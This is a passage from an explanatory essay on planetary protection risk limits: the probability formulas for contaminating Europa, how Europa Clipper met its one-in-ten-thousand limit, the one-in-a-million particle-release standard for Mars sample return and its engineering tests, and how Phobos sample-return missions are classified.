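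The spacecraft also passes only because of the last factor, which the task group called a guess. This factor is the product of four estimates: 0.2 for surviving the conditions on the way, 0.5 for finding the right nutrients, 0.001 for finding a usable source of energy, and 0.01 for being able to grow in the cold or under the pressure of the ocean. Without these estimates, an average of about 38 living cells would reach the ocean. Either all of them would arrive or none would, depending on where the spacecraft landed, so the chance that at least one arrived would be close to the 10 percent chance of landing at an active site. NASA later defined contamination as the arrival of a single living microbe in liquid water, whether or not it can grow. By that definition, the sample mission exceeds the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

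### Galileo and Juno

NASA avoided most of these uncertainties with Galileo, the spacecraft that had provided much of the evidence for Europa's ocean. Controllers sent it into Jupiter in September 2003, following the plan described in SpaceRef's *Galileo Spacecraft to be crashed into Jupiter to Safeguard Europa and Io*. Galileo couldn't hit Europa after burning up in Jupiter's atmosphere, so NASA didn't need to know how many microbes it carried or whether they could grow.

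Juno, which NASA launched toward Jupiter in 2011, did have to calculate its contamination risk. By then COSPAR had adopted a shorter list of factors than the 2000 task group's, but it let missions add others. According to the National Academies, the Juno project did so. An extra survival factor can be reasonable, but because it can't be greater than one, it never raises the estimated risk. A project close to the limit therefore has an incentive to look for more such factors.

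### The objections of 2012

The 2012 committee saw no scientifically defensible way to improve the formula for icy worlds. It thought that no factor in the 2000 calculation, except possibly the chance of landing at an active site, could be confidently estimated even to within a few powers of ten. Even the number of microbes at launch was uncertain, because genetic surveys suggested that microbial diversity might be 1,000 to 10,000 times greater than laboratory cultures show.

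The committee also objected that the factors depend on one another. Burial, for example, affects the radiation dose. The 2000 calculation reduced the number of microbes once for the flight and again for the radiation near Europa. But many of the cells that die in flight are sensitive ones that the later radiation would have killed anyway, so multiplying the two fractions can count some deaths twice and understate the risk of contamination. Planners can also overstate the risk if they assume that every microbe delivered to a moon will grow, and they may then demand a level of cleanliness that nobody can achieve.

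The committee recommended that agencies stop multiplying such factors unless scientific data "unequivocally" established the value, variation and independence of each one. It proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any of the chemical elements that life on Earth needs?
3. Are its physical conditions beyond the known limits of life on Earth?
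4. Does it lack an accessible source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance that the spacecraft contacts a habitable environment within 1,000 years below one in ten thousand?
6. Would a lack of complex organic nutrients in the water prevent microbes damaged by radiation and drying from surviving?
7. Would five hours at 60°C kill every kind of microbe that could multiply there?

If the answer to any of the first six questions is yes, the mission needs no special measures beyond routine cleaning and monitoring. If only the seventh answer is yes, mild heating is enough. If every answer is no, engineers must heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours, about what the Viking landers went through, or the agency may have to cancel the mission. The committee thought only Europa, Saturn's moon Enceladus and Neptune's moon Triton raised special concern.

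These questions avoid multiplying a guess about nutrients by a guess about radiation, but some uncertainty remains because experts must still decide when the data are good enough for a yes. Suppose the correct answer to all seven is no, and experts have an independent 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that at least one mistaken yes lets the mission avoid the full heat treatment is then about 7 percent. The fifth question also keeps the limit of one in ten thousand, so answering it still requires calculating a probability.

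### How Europa Clipper met the limit

NASA kept the probability limit and applied it to Europa Clipper, which it launched in October 2024. The spacecraft is due to reach Jupiter in 2030 and make 49 close flybys of Europa, some only about 25 kilometres above the surface. Its team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a probabilistic risk assessment, a method that breaks an accident into steps and assigns each a probability. Astrobiology Web's *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) reports that the team considered earlier mathematical approaches inadequate, because they led to too much or too little sterilisation. The team's formula, as DiNicola (2026), in *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)*, presents it, adds up a product of three probabilities over all the manoeuvres after which a failure could lead to an impact:

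Pc = Σ Pr(impact) × Pr(resurfacing, given impact) × Pr(survival, given impact and resurfacing)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, which answers the 2012 committee's objection about independence, provided the team estimates the probabilities well. The formula doesn't address the committee's other objection, that nobody knows the values.

NASA's *Biological Cleanliness* put the number of spores on the spacecraft at launch below 350,000. The spore test misses most microbes, so the team's model allows for 1,200 living organisms per spore, or up to 420 million organisms in total.

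The model treats hardware as sterile once it has received 2.5 megarads of radiation on the way. A thick titanium vault shields the main electronics and any microbes inside. The team estimated a 67.5 percent chance that at least one organism would survive if the spacecraft hit Europa and geological activity then disturbed the impact site.

Clipper will orbit Jupiter, but it could hit Europa if it failed at the wrong moment. The team put the chance at 1.25 percent, or one in 80. Aiming farther from Europa would have reduced the risk, but it would have required drastic changes to the mission's science.

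Europa's ice may be anywhere from about 10 to 170 kilometres thick. The team assumed that debris contaminates the ocean as soon as geological activity begins to renew the surface under it, and did not try to calculate how debris might travel through the ice. Craters suggest that the surface is between 20 and 200 million years old on average. If the average age is 65 million years, each square kilometre has about a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of being renewed in 1,000 years. If debris from a shallow crash lands on 1,000 such patches, and each is renewed independently, the chance that at least one is renewed in that time is about 1.5 percent.

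The team's published figures, based on the trajectory planned in December 2020, were:

| Step | Most favourable inputs | Best estimate | Least favourable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper hits Europa | 0.42% | 1.25% | 2.43% |
| Surface under the debris is renewed by the year 3000, given impact | 0.0066% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| At least one organism survives, given both | 70% | 67.5% | 98% |
| Probability of contamination | 1.9 in 10 million | 2.25 in 100,000 | 8.2 in 10,000 |

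The best estimate is less than a quarter of the limit. Surface renewal contributes most of the reduction and is also the most uncertain step. Its highest value is about 530 times its lowest, compared with about six times for impact.

With the least favourable inputs, the risk is eight times the limit. The inputs are unlikely to all be that bad. Still, if there were a 10 percent chance that this case was right, and the best estimate held otherwise, the average risk would be just over the limit of one in ten thousand. Whether Clipper complies therefore depends on how much weight reviewers give to the pessimistic case, which the limit doesn't specify.

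Some of the assumptions are cautious, though. If geological activity renews thousands of square kilometres at a time and all the debris lies in one such area, the chance of renewal in the example falls from 1.5 percent to 1.5 in 100,000. Harrison and North had described a similar effect for microbes that share the same fate.

### Why more cleaning would hardly have helped

DiNicola recalculated the risk for Viking using the project's own method, and found that the final heat sterilisation reduced it from about one in four to about 6 in 100,000 for each mission. For Clipper, he reports that large-scale measures to reduce the number of microbes would not have lowered the risk significantly.

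The difference comes from what counts as contamination. Viking's planners gave each surviving spore a one in a million chance of growing, so a tenfold cut in spores meant roughly a tenfold cut in that part of the risk. For Clipper, one living microbe in the water counts as contamination. If each of N microbes has an independent chance s of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. If s is one in 10,000, about 42,000 of 420 million microbes survive. If cleaning first cuts the number of microbes a thousandfold, about 42 survive. At least one microbe is almost certain to survive in both cases.

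According to Astrobiology Web's summary, sterilisation alone would have had to cut the number of microbes by a factor of ten trillion, or thirteen tenfold reductions. The Viking planners had assumed four such reductions. Most electronics and optics could not withstand this treatment, or would become so unreliable that it defeated the purpose, because a spacecraft that is more likely to fail is also more likely to crash into Europa.

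The project limited spores anyway, to 300 or 1,000 per square metre depending on the hardware, using figures from Mars spacecraft and launch vehicles. *NASA Planetary Protection Updates* (Benardini and Seasly, 2023) reports estimated densities at launch of 58 and 49 spores per square metre, well below both limits.

### The inputs that changed

Clipper's first estimate did not comply. Before a workshop in November 2018, the model gave a probability of contamination of 1.5 in 10,000. Smith and Hendrickson, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, list the inputs that outside experts, NASA officials and the project team agreed to change. They include:

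| Input | Before | After | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of biological exploration | 100 years | 1,000 years, ending in 3000 | Raises it |
| Dose that sterilises hardware | 10 megarads | 2.5 megarads | Lowers it |
| Patches of surface contaminated by each fragment | 4 | 1 | Lowers it |
| Living organisms for each spore | 60,000 | 1,200 | Lowers it |
| Impact angle below which debris ricochets | 30 degrees | Under 15 degrees | Lowers it |

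There were arguments for these changes. Recent laboratory data supported the figure of 1,200, and the European Space Agency was using 2.5 megarads for its own Jupiter mission. The experts also rejected a proposal to assume lower recontamination in modern clean rooms until researchers had published better data. But when the participants relaxed the inputs, they knew that the mission was failing its requirement. A spore limit would have left them less room to make such changes.

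The radiation dose is the easiest of these to question. According to the 2000 task group's table, 80 percent of the most resistant cells survive 1 megarad and 10 percent survive 4 megarads, so 2.5 megarads would leave many of them alive. The mistake would matter little here, because even if an organism were certain to survive, the best estimate would rise only to 3.3 in 100,000.

The period of exploration matters far more. The 2000 task group had wanted protection with no end date, and the National Academies warned that over 10 to 100 million years, material on Europa's surface would probably be carried into the deep ice or the ocean. Given enough time, renewal becomes almost certain in Clipper's model, and DiNicola calls it "imperative" that the project had a defined period. That period is 1,000 years, a round number between 100 and 10,000. Smith and Hendrickson explain that 100 years seemed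 too short because a mission to the outer planets takes decades, and that nobody had a solid justification for 10,000 years, given the pace of technology and the length of human civilisation.

A longer period could have put Clipper over the limit. The 2000 task group estimated that debris under a metre of ice would take 7,000 years to receive 7 megarads. If microbes in Clipper's debris stayed alive that long, and planners counted all 7,000 years, the best estimate would be about 1.6 in 10,000.

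Clipper would also have passed the 2012 committee's fifth question. Multiplying the best estimates for impact and renewal gives 3.3 in 100,000, without using any biological estimates. The team still calculated the probability that the committee wanted to abandon, but it based most of the calculation on geology, the part of the old formula that the committee trusted most.

### The present rule

COSPAR adopted the one-in-ten-thousand limit for Europa after the 2000 report and later extended it to other icy bodies. Its 2026 policy keeps the limit, which applies to each mission over a period of 1,000 years from the beginning of this century. The limit covers any region warmer than −28°C. Ice warms with depth, so a microbe can enter such a region well before it reaches the ocean.

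NASA's standard, which Benardini and Seasly quote, sets the same limit over the same 1,000 years. It applies to an organism entering a "potentially habitable aqueous environment", such as a body of liquid water or brine. Neither rule requires the organism to multiply, so planners no longer need the guess about growth that the 2000 sample calculation depended on.

Because COSPAR uses a fixed end date, debris from a crash in 2030 counts for 970 years, but debris from an identical crash in 2900 would count for only 100. The calculated risk of the later crash would be roughly a tenth as large, although the danger to the moon would be the same.

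The rule also allows a spacecraft to crash into an icy moon on purpose. In 2023 NASA was considering disposing of Clipper on Ganymede or Callisto, two other moons of Jupiter thought to have oceans. Ganymede's ice is at least 50 kilometres thick, and even its younger terrain is about 2 billion years old, so debris is very unlikely to be carried down to the ocean by the year 3000.

The same kind of model has since also changed the design of a proposed Europa lander. Engineers had considered a system to incinerate the lander at the end of its work. DiNicola reports that the system proved unnecessary for meeting the limit, because much of the risk came from a rocket motor that the lander would drop during descent. His group is now adapting the method to Mars, beginning with a new assessment of Viking.

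## One in a million for Mars sample return

For samples from Mars, the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle, 0.01 micrometres or more across, into Earth's environment must be less than one in a million. This limit is a hundred times smaller than the one for icy moons, and it applies to particles instead of organisms. A study group recommended these figures in the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012). The European engineering standard of 2019 repeats them, and *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019) applies them to a Japanese mission to the moons of Mars.

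The rule applies equally to releases of any size. A capsule that burst and scattered all its rock would break it, and so would one that shed a single grain of dust.

### The letter of 1999

In June 1999 John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer, sent draft requirements to the engineers planning a sample return with CNES, the French space agency. His letter set the limit at one in a million for particles of 0.2 micrometres or more. According to the European Science Foundation, the intention was to start from a level that the public and governments already widely accepted, and that was strict enough for planners to see early on how containment would affect the mission's design and cost. The letter left the number open to discussion, and the study group kept it thirteen years later. Rummel co-wrote the group's report, so, like Hall at Florence, he helped to review a figure that was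 already in use.

*A Reliable Earth Return System for Safe Recovery of Mars Samples* (Braun, Killough and colleagues, 2000) describes the draft as a limit on the "total mean probability" of release. "Total" means that every possible route of escape counts towards the same one in a million. Because the limit is on the mean, engineers who are unsure of their estimate must average over the possibilities. Suppose they think a capsule will fail once in ten million landings, but see a 1 percent chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in a thousand. The average is then about one in 100,000, ten times the limit. To comply, they would have to reduce the chance of such a mistake to below about one in a thousand. The 2012 wording leaves out "mean", so it doesn't specify how much weight a pessimistic case should get, and neither does the limit for Europa Clipper.

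Rummel could have asked for a gas-tight container instead of setting a particle size, but the study group thought one would be much harder to engineer and monitor. Sensors are often less reliable than the equipment they monitor, and while a capsule is entering the atmosphere there is almost no time to work out whether an alarm means a leak or a broken sensor. Microbes and the dust grains that carry them are solid, so engineers can design a container to hold back anything above a given size.

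A 1997 report called for missions to check the container's seal during every phase of the flight. In *Sample Containment and Biohazard Evaluation* (2009), a National Academies committee called this constant monitoring overly prescriptive, because the need to verify containment on the way home had been an obstacle in earlier mission studies. The committee suggested that the money might be better spent on extra seals.

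### From 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres

The original size of 0.2 micrometres came from laboratory practice, where microbiologists called air or a liquid sterile if they had filtered out everything that size or larger. A National Research Council workshop in the same year supported the choice by putting the smallest possible free-living cell at 0.25 micrometres, give or take 0.05.

The workshop based its argument on how much a cell has to contain. A cell 0.05 micrometres across, the size of the fossils some scientists had claimed to see in a Martian meteorite, would have room for only about eight genes. In 2012 the study group used similar reasoning to calculate that a cell with 250 genes, allowing for water, would be about 0.14 micrometres across, and that one able to live on carbon dioxide, with about 750 genes, would be about 0.16. Biologists had also found microbes smaller than the old limit.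 Some bacteria from a melted ice core had grown after passing through a filter with a 0.1-micrometre cutoff.

| Object | Diameter in micrometres |
|---|---|
| Limit of 1999 | 0.2 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique*, among the smallest free-living microbes | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Smallest known virus | 0.017 |
| Limit of 2012 | 0.01 |

These microbes alone would not have required a limit of 0.01 micrometres. The group went that low mainly because of viruses and gene transfer agents, virus-like particles that carry pieces of one microbe's genes into another. If Mars has life resembling Earth's, it probably has viruses too, and the group could not rule out that they would interact with organisms on Earth. The new limit cut the permitted particle diameter by a factor of 20 and the volume by a factor of 8,000.

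The group rated the danger from such particles as "almost negligible", far below the already low danger from free-living microbes. It considered a limit of 0.05 micrometres small enough to exclude free-living microbes, but made the limit five times smaller because nobody could show that the risk from the other particles was zero. That reasoning would justify almost any precaution, so the group allowed an exception based on cost. Engineers may plan for a size of up to 0.05 micrometres if they show that they cannot achieve a smaller one at reasonable cost, and if independent international experts agree that releasing a particle of that size would be tolerable.

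The group considered the release of anything larger than 0.05 micrometres unacceptable "under any circumstance". This presumably means that nobody may relax the size limit any further, rather than that the probability of release must be zero, since any container has some chance of failing.

### Release is not the same as harm

The study group borrowed a definition of risk with three parts: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what happens if it does. The limit covers only the first two. The group therefore called it a level of assurance, meaning the required probability that no unsterilised particle above the stated size gets out. It insisted that this was not an acceptable level of risk. A simple product shows the difference:

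chance of harm = chance of release × chance that a release does harm

The group held that engineers could calculate the first factor but nobody could calculate the second, because nobody knows whether Mars has life, whether a given sample would contain any, or how Martian life would behave on Earth. Experts agree that the chance is low, but this is a subjective probability.

The limit is still useful, because the second factor can't be greater than one. If the chance of release is below one in a million, the chance of harm from a release is also below one in a million, whatever lives on Mars. NASA did something similar for Europa when it counted any living organism that reached water as contamination, whether or not it could grow there. But the limit doesn't cap how bad the harm might be, and it is the same for an organism that would spoil one field of crops as for one that would spread around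 the world.

The group described the level of assurance as a "reduction factor" and used the Ulysses probe, which carried plutonium into space in 1990, as an example. Reviewers calculated that an accidental release would add at most 1.5 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. They put the chance of such a release below one in 100,000, so the added risk was at most 1.5 in 100 billion. The Ulysses reviewers could estimate both the harm from a release and its probability, but for Mars, engineers know how much containment reduces the danger without knowing how large the danger would be otherwise.

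The group cites a model of a high-security laboratory planned for central Boston, in which one unnoticed infection with the SARS virus had a 38 percent chance of spreading to at least one member of the public and an 8.8 percent chance of causing 100 or more infections. Such a model needs an incubation period, a transmission rate and a death rate, none of which is known for a Martian organism.

There are good reasons to expect a Martian microbe to do little harm. Oxygen would poison an organism that had never had to cope with it, and Earth's microbes would compete with the organism or eat it. But Lederberg, whose warnings had helped to start planetary protection, wrote in 1999 of "a conceptual impasse", because the microbe would have no adaptations for infecting people and human immune systems would have none for fighting it.

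The limit is also easiest to calculate for the journey to the laboratory, because engineers have much more evidence about how often a weld will crack than about how often a tired technician will skip a step. But judging from past escapes of dangerous microbes, the group thought the most likely cause of a release would be human error or a deliberate act after the samples arrived. Its instructions did not include human factors.

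### How one in a million became a standard

To judge whether one in a million was strict enough, the study group looked at what other regulators used. Citing a 1991 source by Kelly, it traced the figure to a 1973 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice concerned risks so small that regulators could treat them as "essentially zero" and take no further action. The US Food and Drug Administration then adopted one in a million as the greatest lifetime risk that met this description, apparently without consulting many experts. Other agencies copied the figure. The group called it a "gold standard" but found it almost impossible to locate a justification for it.

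The agencies apply the number to different risks. The Food and Drug Administration uses it for the lifetime risk of cancer from eating meat from animals exposed to carcinogens. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it for the risk of dying in a single year. An annual risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 13,000 over 75 years, so the British figure allows a far higher lifetime risk than the American one. Regulators originally used the number as a level below which they need not act, whereas for Mars samples it is a level that engineers must reach.

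All these limits protect one person from a known hazard. The group therefore also looked at fields that limit an event whose consequences vary or are unknown:

| Event | Limit | Counted for each |
|---|---|---|
| Living microbe on a sterilised medical item | 1 in a million | item |
| Catastrophic aircraft accident, all causes | 1 in a million | hour of flight |
| Large radioactive release, future reactors | 1 in a million | reactor and year |
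| Escape of a Martian particle | 1 in a million | mission |

The first three rows apply to activities that people repeat many times. If hospitals use 100 million sterilised items in a year, and each just meets its limit, they should expect about 100 items with a living microbe, each of which would threaten one patient. A sample return may happen only once, and its worst outcome might affect more than one patient or one aircraft. It isn't clear whether this comparison should make the limit for sample return stricter or looser.

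The numbers were also chosen in different ways. Aviation regulators started with accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, so the regulators allowed new designs one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each of them once in a billion hours. Later accidents can show whether the total holds. For medical sterilisation, which is closest to the Mars case, the US Centers for Disease Control called the choice of one in a million "strictly arbitrary" and unconnected with any observed infections.

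The study group concluded that the limit was appropriate and in line with international standards. Its survey shows that regulators widely accept the number, which was one of the reasons for choosing it in 1999. But none of the agencies that use the number were considering Martian organisms, so their acceptance doesn't show that it is appropriate for one.

### Best available technology

Because it could not calculate the harm, the group turned to the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious possible danger before science has settled how large it is. Lawyers and regulators mean several different things by this. The group considered four versions and rejected three:

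- Uncertainty alone should not stop a government from regulating. The group thought this too weak, because neither the public nor politicians would accept a sample return without controls.
- Regulators should keep an activity safely below the level at which harm appears. For Mars, nobody knows that level.
- Regulators should ban an activity unless its promoters show that it carries no appreciable risk. Nobody can show this for Mars samples, so the mission could not fly.

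This left the requirement to use the best available technology to reduce the danger. The group's objection to a ban is open to question, since someone who thinks the samples should stay on Mars would regard cancellation as the right result. Ruling out the other options supports this requirement only if the mission's scientific value justifies some risk, which the group believed it did.

Radiation safety uses a similar idea. Operators must keep doses as low as they reasonably can, weighing the cost of further cuts against the benefit to health. They can do this because they know roughly how much harm a dose causes. Regulators who apply pollution rules based on the best available technique don't need that knowledge, because they judge whether the operator could reasonably release less. The group wanted Mars engineers to reduce both the chance of a release and its size in this way, which partly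 makes up for a limit that is the same whether one particle or the whole cargo escapes.

On its own, however, a "best available" rule would allow whatever current technology can do, even if that is poor. The group therefore kept one in a million as a minimum standard. If existing technology can't meet it, engineers must develop something better.

The group also wanted experts to review the particle size and the probability regularly, since a sample return takes more than ten years from design to storage and microbiology can change a good deal in that time. The 2012 review changed the size because of new knowledge about small organisms. It is harder to see what discovery could change the probability, which came from convention. The group asked for a forum on the ethical and social questions, open to every country, because an accident could affect countries that took no part in the mission.

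### From Mars orbit to the ground

NASA's *The Safety of Mars Sample Return* (2022) describes how NASA and the European Space Agency planned to contain Martian material. A rocket would carry a volleyball-sized container of sample tubes from the surface into Mars orbit. A European spacecraft would catch the container and seal it inside a vessel, using heat to sterilise any dust caught in the joint. Machinery would then move this vessel into a clean chamber, seal it inside a second vessel, and place both in the entry capsule. Before leaving Mars orbit, the spacecraft would discard much of the equipment that had handled the container.

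COSPAR's rules require officials to approve continuing the mission before launch from Earth, before departure from Mars, and before the capsule is committed to entering Earth's atmosphere. NASA planned to keep the returning spacecraft aimed away from Earth until a few days before landing. If the seals looked doubtful, controllers could let it fly past Earth, much as Jaffe's generation aimed flybys wide of Mars. Because a parachute could fail, the capsule would land without one, entering the atmosphere at nearly 27,000 miles an hour and slowing to about 90 before it hit the ground.

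Two vessels are much safer than one only if they don't fail together. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of failing on landing. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one landing in a million. But if one failure in a hundred comes from an impact so hard that it breaks both vessels, the chance that both fail rises to about 11 in a million. The same applies to a seal backed up by a leak detector. Engineers can multiply the chance that the seal fails by the chance that the detector misses the leak, provided that whatever damages the seal doesn't also damage the detector.

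Braun and colleagues reported the first probabilistic risk assessment of a capsule that would land in this way. The four main concerns were the heat shield, the capsule's orientation and stability during entry, its strength on impact, and the ability of ground crews to track and recover it. They concluded that such a design could meet the one-in-a-million limit "with the proper development program", but this was a forecast made in 2000, before anyone had finished designing the capsule.

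The statistical study *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Assessment for Mars Sample Return* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about a later capsule. It used a Gaussian process, a method that predicts results for untested conditions from results for tested ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The study examined how the capsule withstands the stresses of its return and found that the goal of a 0.999999 probability of success was feasible. If that goal covers the whole mission, the capsule can't use all of the permitted one-in-a-million chance of failure. If ten independent routes of escape share the limit equally, each may have a chance of only one in ten million.

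A small meteoroid could also pierce the capsule on the way home, before the heat and shock of entry. A shield covers the capsule while it is attached to the larger spacecraft. McKown, a systems engineer based at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the analysis of this danger as significantly more rigorous than for earlier missions. But *Mars Sample Return Earth Entry System Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk* notes that the uncertainty in many parts of such a calculation is "often difficult to quantify or even estimate".

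Even perfect seals would not remove dust from the outside of the capsule. A particle stuck to an outer surface counts as released if it reaches Earth unsterilised, and no sensor can find one reliably enough to show that the capsule meets the limit. The European Science Foundation therefore suggested indirect methods: keeping dust off the surfaces, sterilising them, and relying where possible on the heat of entry. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces*, a 2026 paper, adds that conditions in orbit around Mars can inactivate microbes on outer surfaces and dust within a few Martian days.

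The word "unsterilised" makes the limit depend again on an assumption about Martian biology. Nobody can test a sterilisation method on Martian organisms, so engineers have to test it on organisms from Earth. Craven, Winters and colleagues (2021), in *Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection*, report that a group of sterilisation experts found this reasonable after a qualitative discussion. The experts thought that Martian life would most likely depend on carbon and water, and would at least have the same kinds of chemical bonds, which strong enough heat or radiation breaks. If they were wrong, engineers could count a particle as sterile while something on it was still alive, and the calculated chance of release would not account for it.

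### What tests can establish

Engineers can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million through repeated landings. If a capsule lands n times without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so they would need about three million landings without a failure to reach the limit.

There is much less evidence for some parts. NASA slides on one design discuss a heat shield made of carbon phenolic, which the US military uses on ballistic missiles. The missiles are slender and use only one form of the material, while the capsule is blunt and also needs another form, described in the slides as the weakest link. Only five planetary probes, four at Venus and one at Jupiter, offered closer experience, and according to the slides, that was too little data to establish reliability. Even if all five shields worked perfectly, that would show with 95 percent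 confidence only that the failure rate is below 45 percent.

A test can still reveal a mistake in the design. Braun and colleagues wanted to launch a full-size capsule and recover it a year or two before the real mission, and expected this one flight to address more than half of the risk elements. Suppose engineers see a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would make half of all landings fail, and believe that a capsule without the flaw fails once in ten million landings. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability of failure is about 1 in 200. One successful flight roughly halves it, and 13 in a row bring it below one in a million. If the flaw would cause only one landing in a hundred to fail, getting below one in a million would take about 470 successes in a row. A few tests are therefore good at finding flaws that cause frequent failures, but would almost certainly miss one that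 causes a failure once in 10,000 landings.

Engineers therefore also test parts under greater loads than they expect in flight, to measure their spare strength. NASA planned to show that the capsule and its vessels could withstand forces well beyond those of entry and landing. To convert spare strength into a probability of failure, engineers need to know how much both the load and the strength vary. If the margin between them follows a normal distribution, its average must be about 4.75 standard deviations above zero for the failure rate to be as low as one in a million. If extreme values are somewhat more common, as in Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a margin with the same average and standard deviation gives a failure rate of about one in 1,200. A few dozen tests would rarely show which distribution is right.

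Tests can support a claim that the capsule is strong and that engineers have found its obvious faults. Getting from there to one in a million requires assumptions about rare loads, shared causes of failure and faults nobody has thought of. Chamberlain had the same difficulty with his failure diagrams in 1967. The calculation is better supported than the old estimates of growth on Mars, because engineers can build and break the parts it covers, but its last few powers of ten still come from a model.

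### When samples may leave containment

Once the samples are in a laboratory, someone must decide whether to release them. Sterilised samples can leave at any time, but the heat or radiation used to sterilise them may destroy what scientists want to study. When the National Academies studied the question in 2009, no laboratory yet combined containment with protection from dirt. Laboratories for dangerous microbes keep the air pressure low so that air leaks in rather than out, but that air brings in dirt, so laboratories for space rocks keep the pressure high and let air leak out.

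Earlier rules for releasing samples conflicted. A 2002 National Research Council report would have allowed small untreated portions out if the sample contained no detectable carbon compounds and no signs of life. NASA's draft protocol of the same year required every solid sample to go through complete hazard testing first, unless someone had sterilised it. In *COSPAR Sample Safety Assessment Framework (SSAF)*, Kminek, Benardini and colleagues (2022) set out a common approach, which a team of NASA and European Space Agency experts then built on. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, describe the team's proposed protocol. It has three steps:

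1. Scientists measure how much the material varies within and between sample tubes, and work out how many small portions they need to test.
2. They compare the organic molecules in those portions with what chemistry would produce without life.
3. If they find signs of life, they try to establish whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from Earth.

If scientists find signs of recent Martian life, or of life they can't trace to Earth, the samples stay in containment during a "hold and review". The team did not ask scientists to show that an organism was harmful, or even that it could reproduce, because it knew of no definitive way to do so. Most microbes on Earth are hard to grow in a laboratory, and a Martian one might be even harder. Like the limit on particles, the protocol replaces a question about harm with one that scientists are more likely to be able to answer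 with instruments.

If tests find no sign of life, the samples stay in containment until the evidence passes a statistical threshold. The method is Bayesian, so each clean result lowers the estimated probability that a sample contains a hazard. McDonnell and colleagues give no value for the threshold and cite the statistical work as unpublished. A 2025 seminar abstract, UNSW's *Mars Sample Return MSR mission Bayesian statistics for planetary protection*, gives one in a million as an example. This would limit the chance that a released sample contains a hazard, whereas the earlier limit was on the chance that a particle escapes.

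As an invented example of such a rule, suppose scientists begin with a one in a thousand chance that a tube contains living organisms, and that a test on one portion would detect them half the time. If the tests are independent, ten clean portions bring the chance just below one in a million. Starting from one in a hundred, they would need 14. Someone who started below one in a million would need no tests. The starting value therefore matters as much as the threshold, and there are no data from the samples to set the starting value.

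The assumption of independence is again the weak point. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that any organisms present are of a kind the tests can't detect. Then the chance that the tube contains life never falls below about one in 100,000, ten times the threshold, however many portions test clean. Uneven samples cause a similar problem. The National Academies warned that microbes in rock gather in pores, cracks and tiny pockets of fluid, so a portion taken from the wrong place could give a false negative. They recommended mapping the rock first with non-destructive methods. More tests also use up more of the sample, and Perseverance's samples weigh only about 10 to 25 grams each.

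Contamination from Earth can cause the opposite mistake, especially because the samples probably contain very little organic carbon. The team proposed comparing any genetic sequences with those of known organisms, including microbes that technicians had collected from the spacecraft before launch. The team would treat a sequence with no match as potentially hazardous until scientists showed otherwise.

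The samples are still on Mars, and the expected date of their return has moved repeatedly. Craven and colleagues gave 2031 as the earliest date, and in 2022 NASA expected the samples in the early 2030s. By October 2025, *The abiotic background as a central component* (2025) gave the mid-2030s, while the UNSW abstract gave about 2040. A return in 2040 would come 41 years after Rummel's letter. In May 2026 McDonnell and colleagues described their protocol as still under consideration by the two agencies.

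## Samples from Phobos and the same limit

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) plans to bring back samples from Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons, with its Martian Moons eXploration mission. Planners assume that samples taken on Mars might contain something living and limit the chance that it escapes, whereas for Phobos they first had to decide whether containment was necessary. Phobos is about 22 kilometres across and has no atmosphere, but rock from Mars has landed on it and might have carried microbes.

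If the chance that the sample contains even one unsterilised particle of the size set for Mars samples is below the same one in a million, the mission counts as an "unrestricted Earth return" and needs no containment. Otherwise it is "restricted", like a mission to Mars. The Mars limit applies to the chance that a particle escapes from its container, and the Phobos limit to the chance that the sample contains such a particle at all. The two are consistent because, without a container, everything in the sample gets out.

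In 2016 NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) asked for advice on the classification. A joint committee of the US National Academies and the European Science Foundation compared the work of two teams and published its advice in *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019). SterLim, a European group working for ESA, described its experiments and models in *The transfer of unsterilized material from Mars to Phobos*. The JAXA team published two papers, both titled *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return*.

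### How Martian rock reaches Phobos

An asteroid that hits Mars throws up rock, and rock that leaves faster than 3.8 kilometres a second can reach Phobos. Only recent impacts matter, because cosmic radiation sterilises the top 10 centimetres of the moon within about 2 million years. The most likely source of surviving microbes is the impact that formed Zunil, a crater 10 kilometres wide, between 100,000 and 1 million years ago. In the second JAXA paper, Kurosawa and colleagues assumed the youngest age, which leaves the most microbes alive. They simulated the impact 10,000 times and found that on average 2 million kilograms of Martian rock hit Phobos.

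They treated this as 1.4 million rocks, each 10 centimetres across. Gravity on Phobos is so weak that each rock digs a crater about 10 metres wide. The rock shatters, and about 22 percent of it stays in the crater, mixed into a layer of loose soil about a metre thick. The rest flies into orbit around Mars and later settles over the whole moon as a film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, where radiation kills almost everything within 2,000 years. Nearly all the survivors are therefore in the craters, which cover 3.4 percent of the surface.

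### From Martian soil to the sample

The table follows the JAXA team's baseline case for a sample taken from the top 10 centimetres at a random place on Phobos.

| Step | Factor | Living microbes per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Martian soil | | 100 million |
| Survive being thrown off Mars | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Survive hitting Phobos | 0.000029 | 290 |
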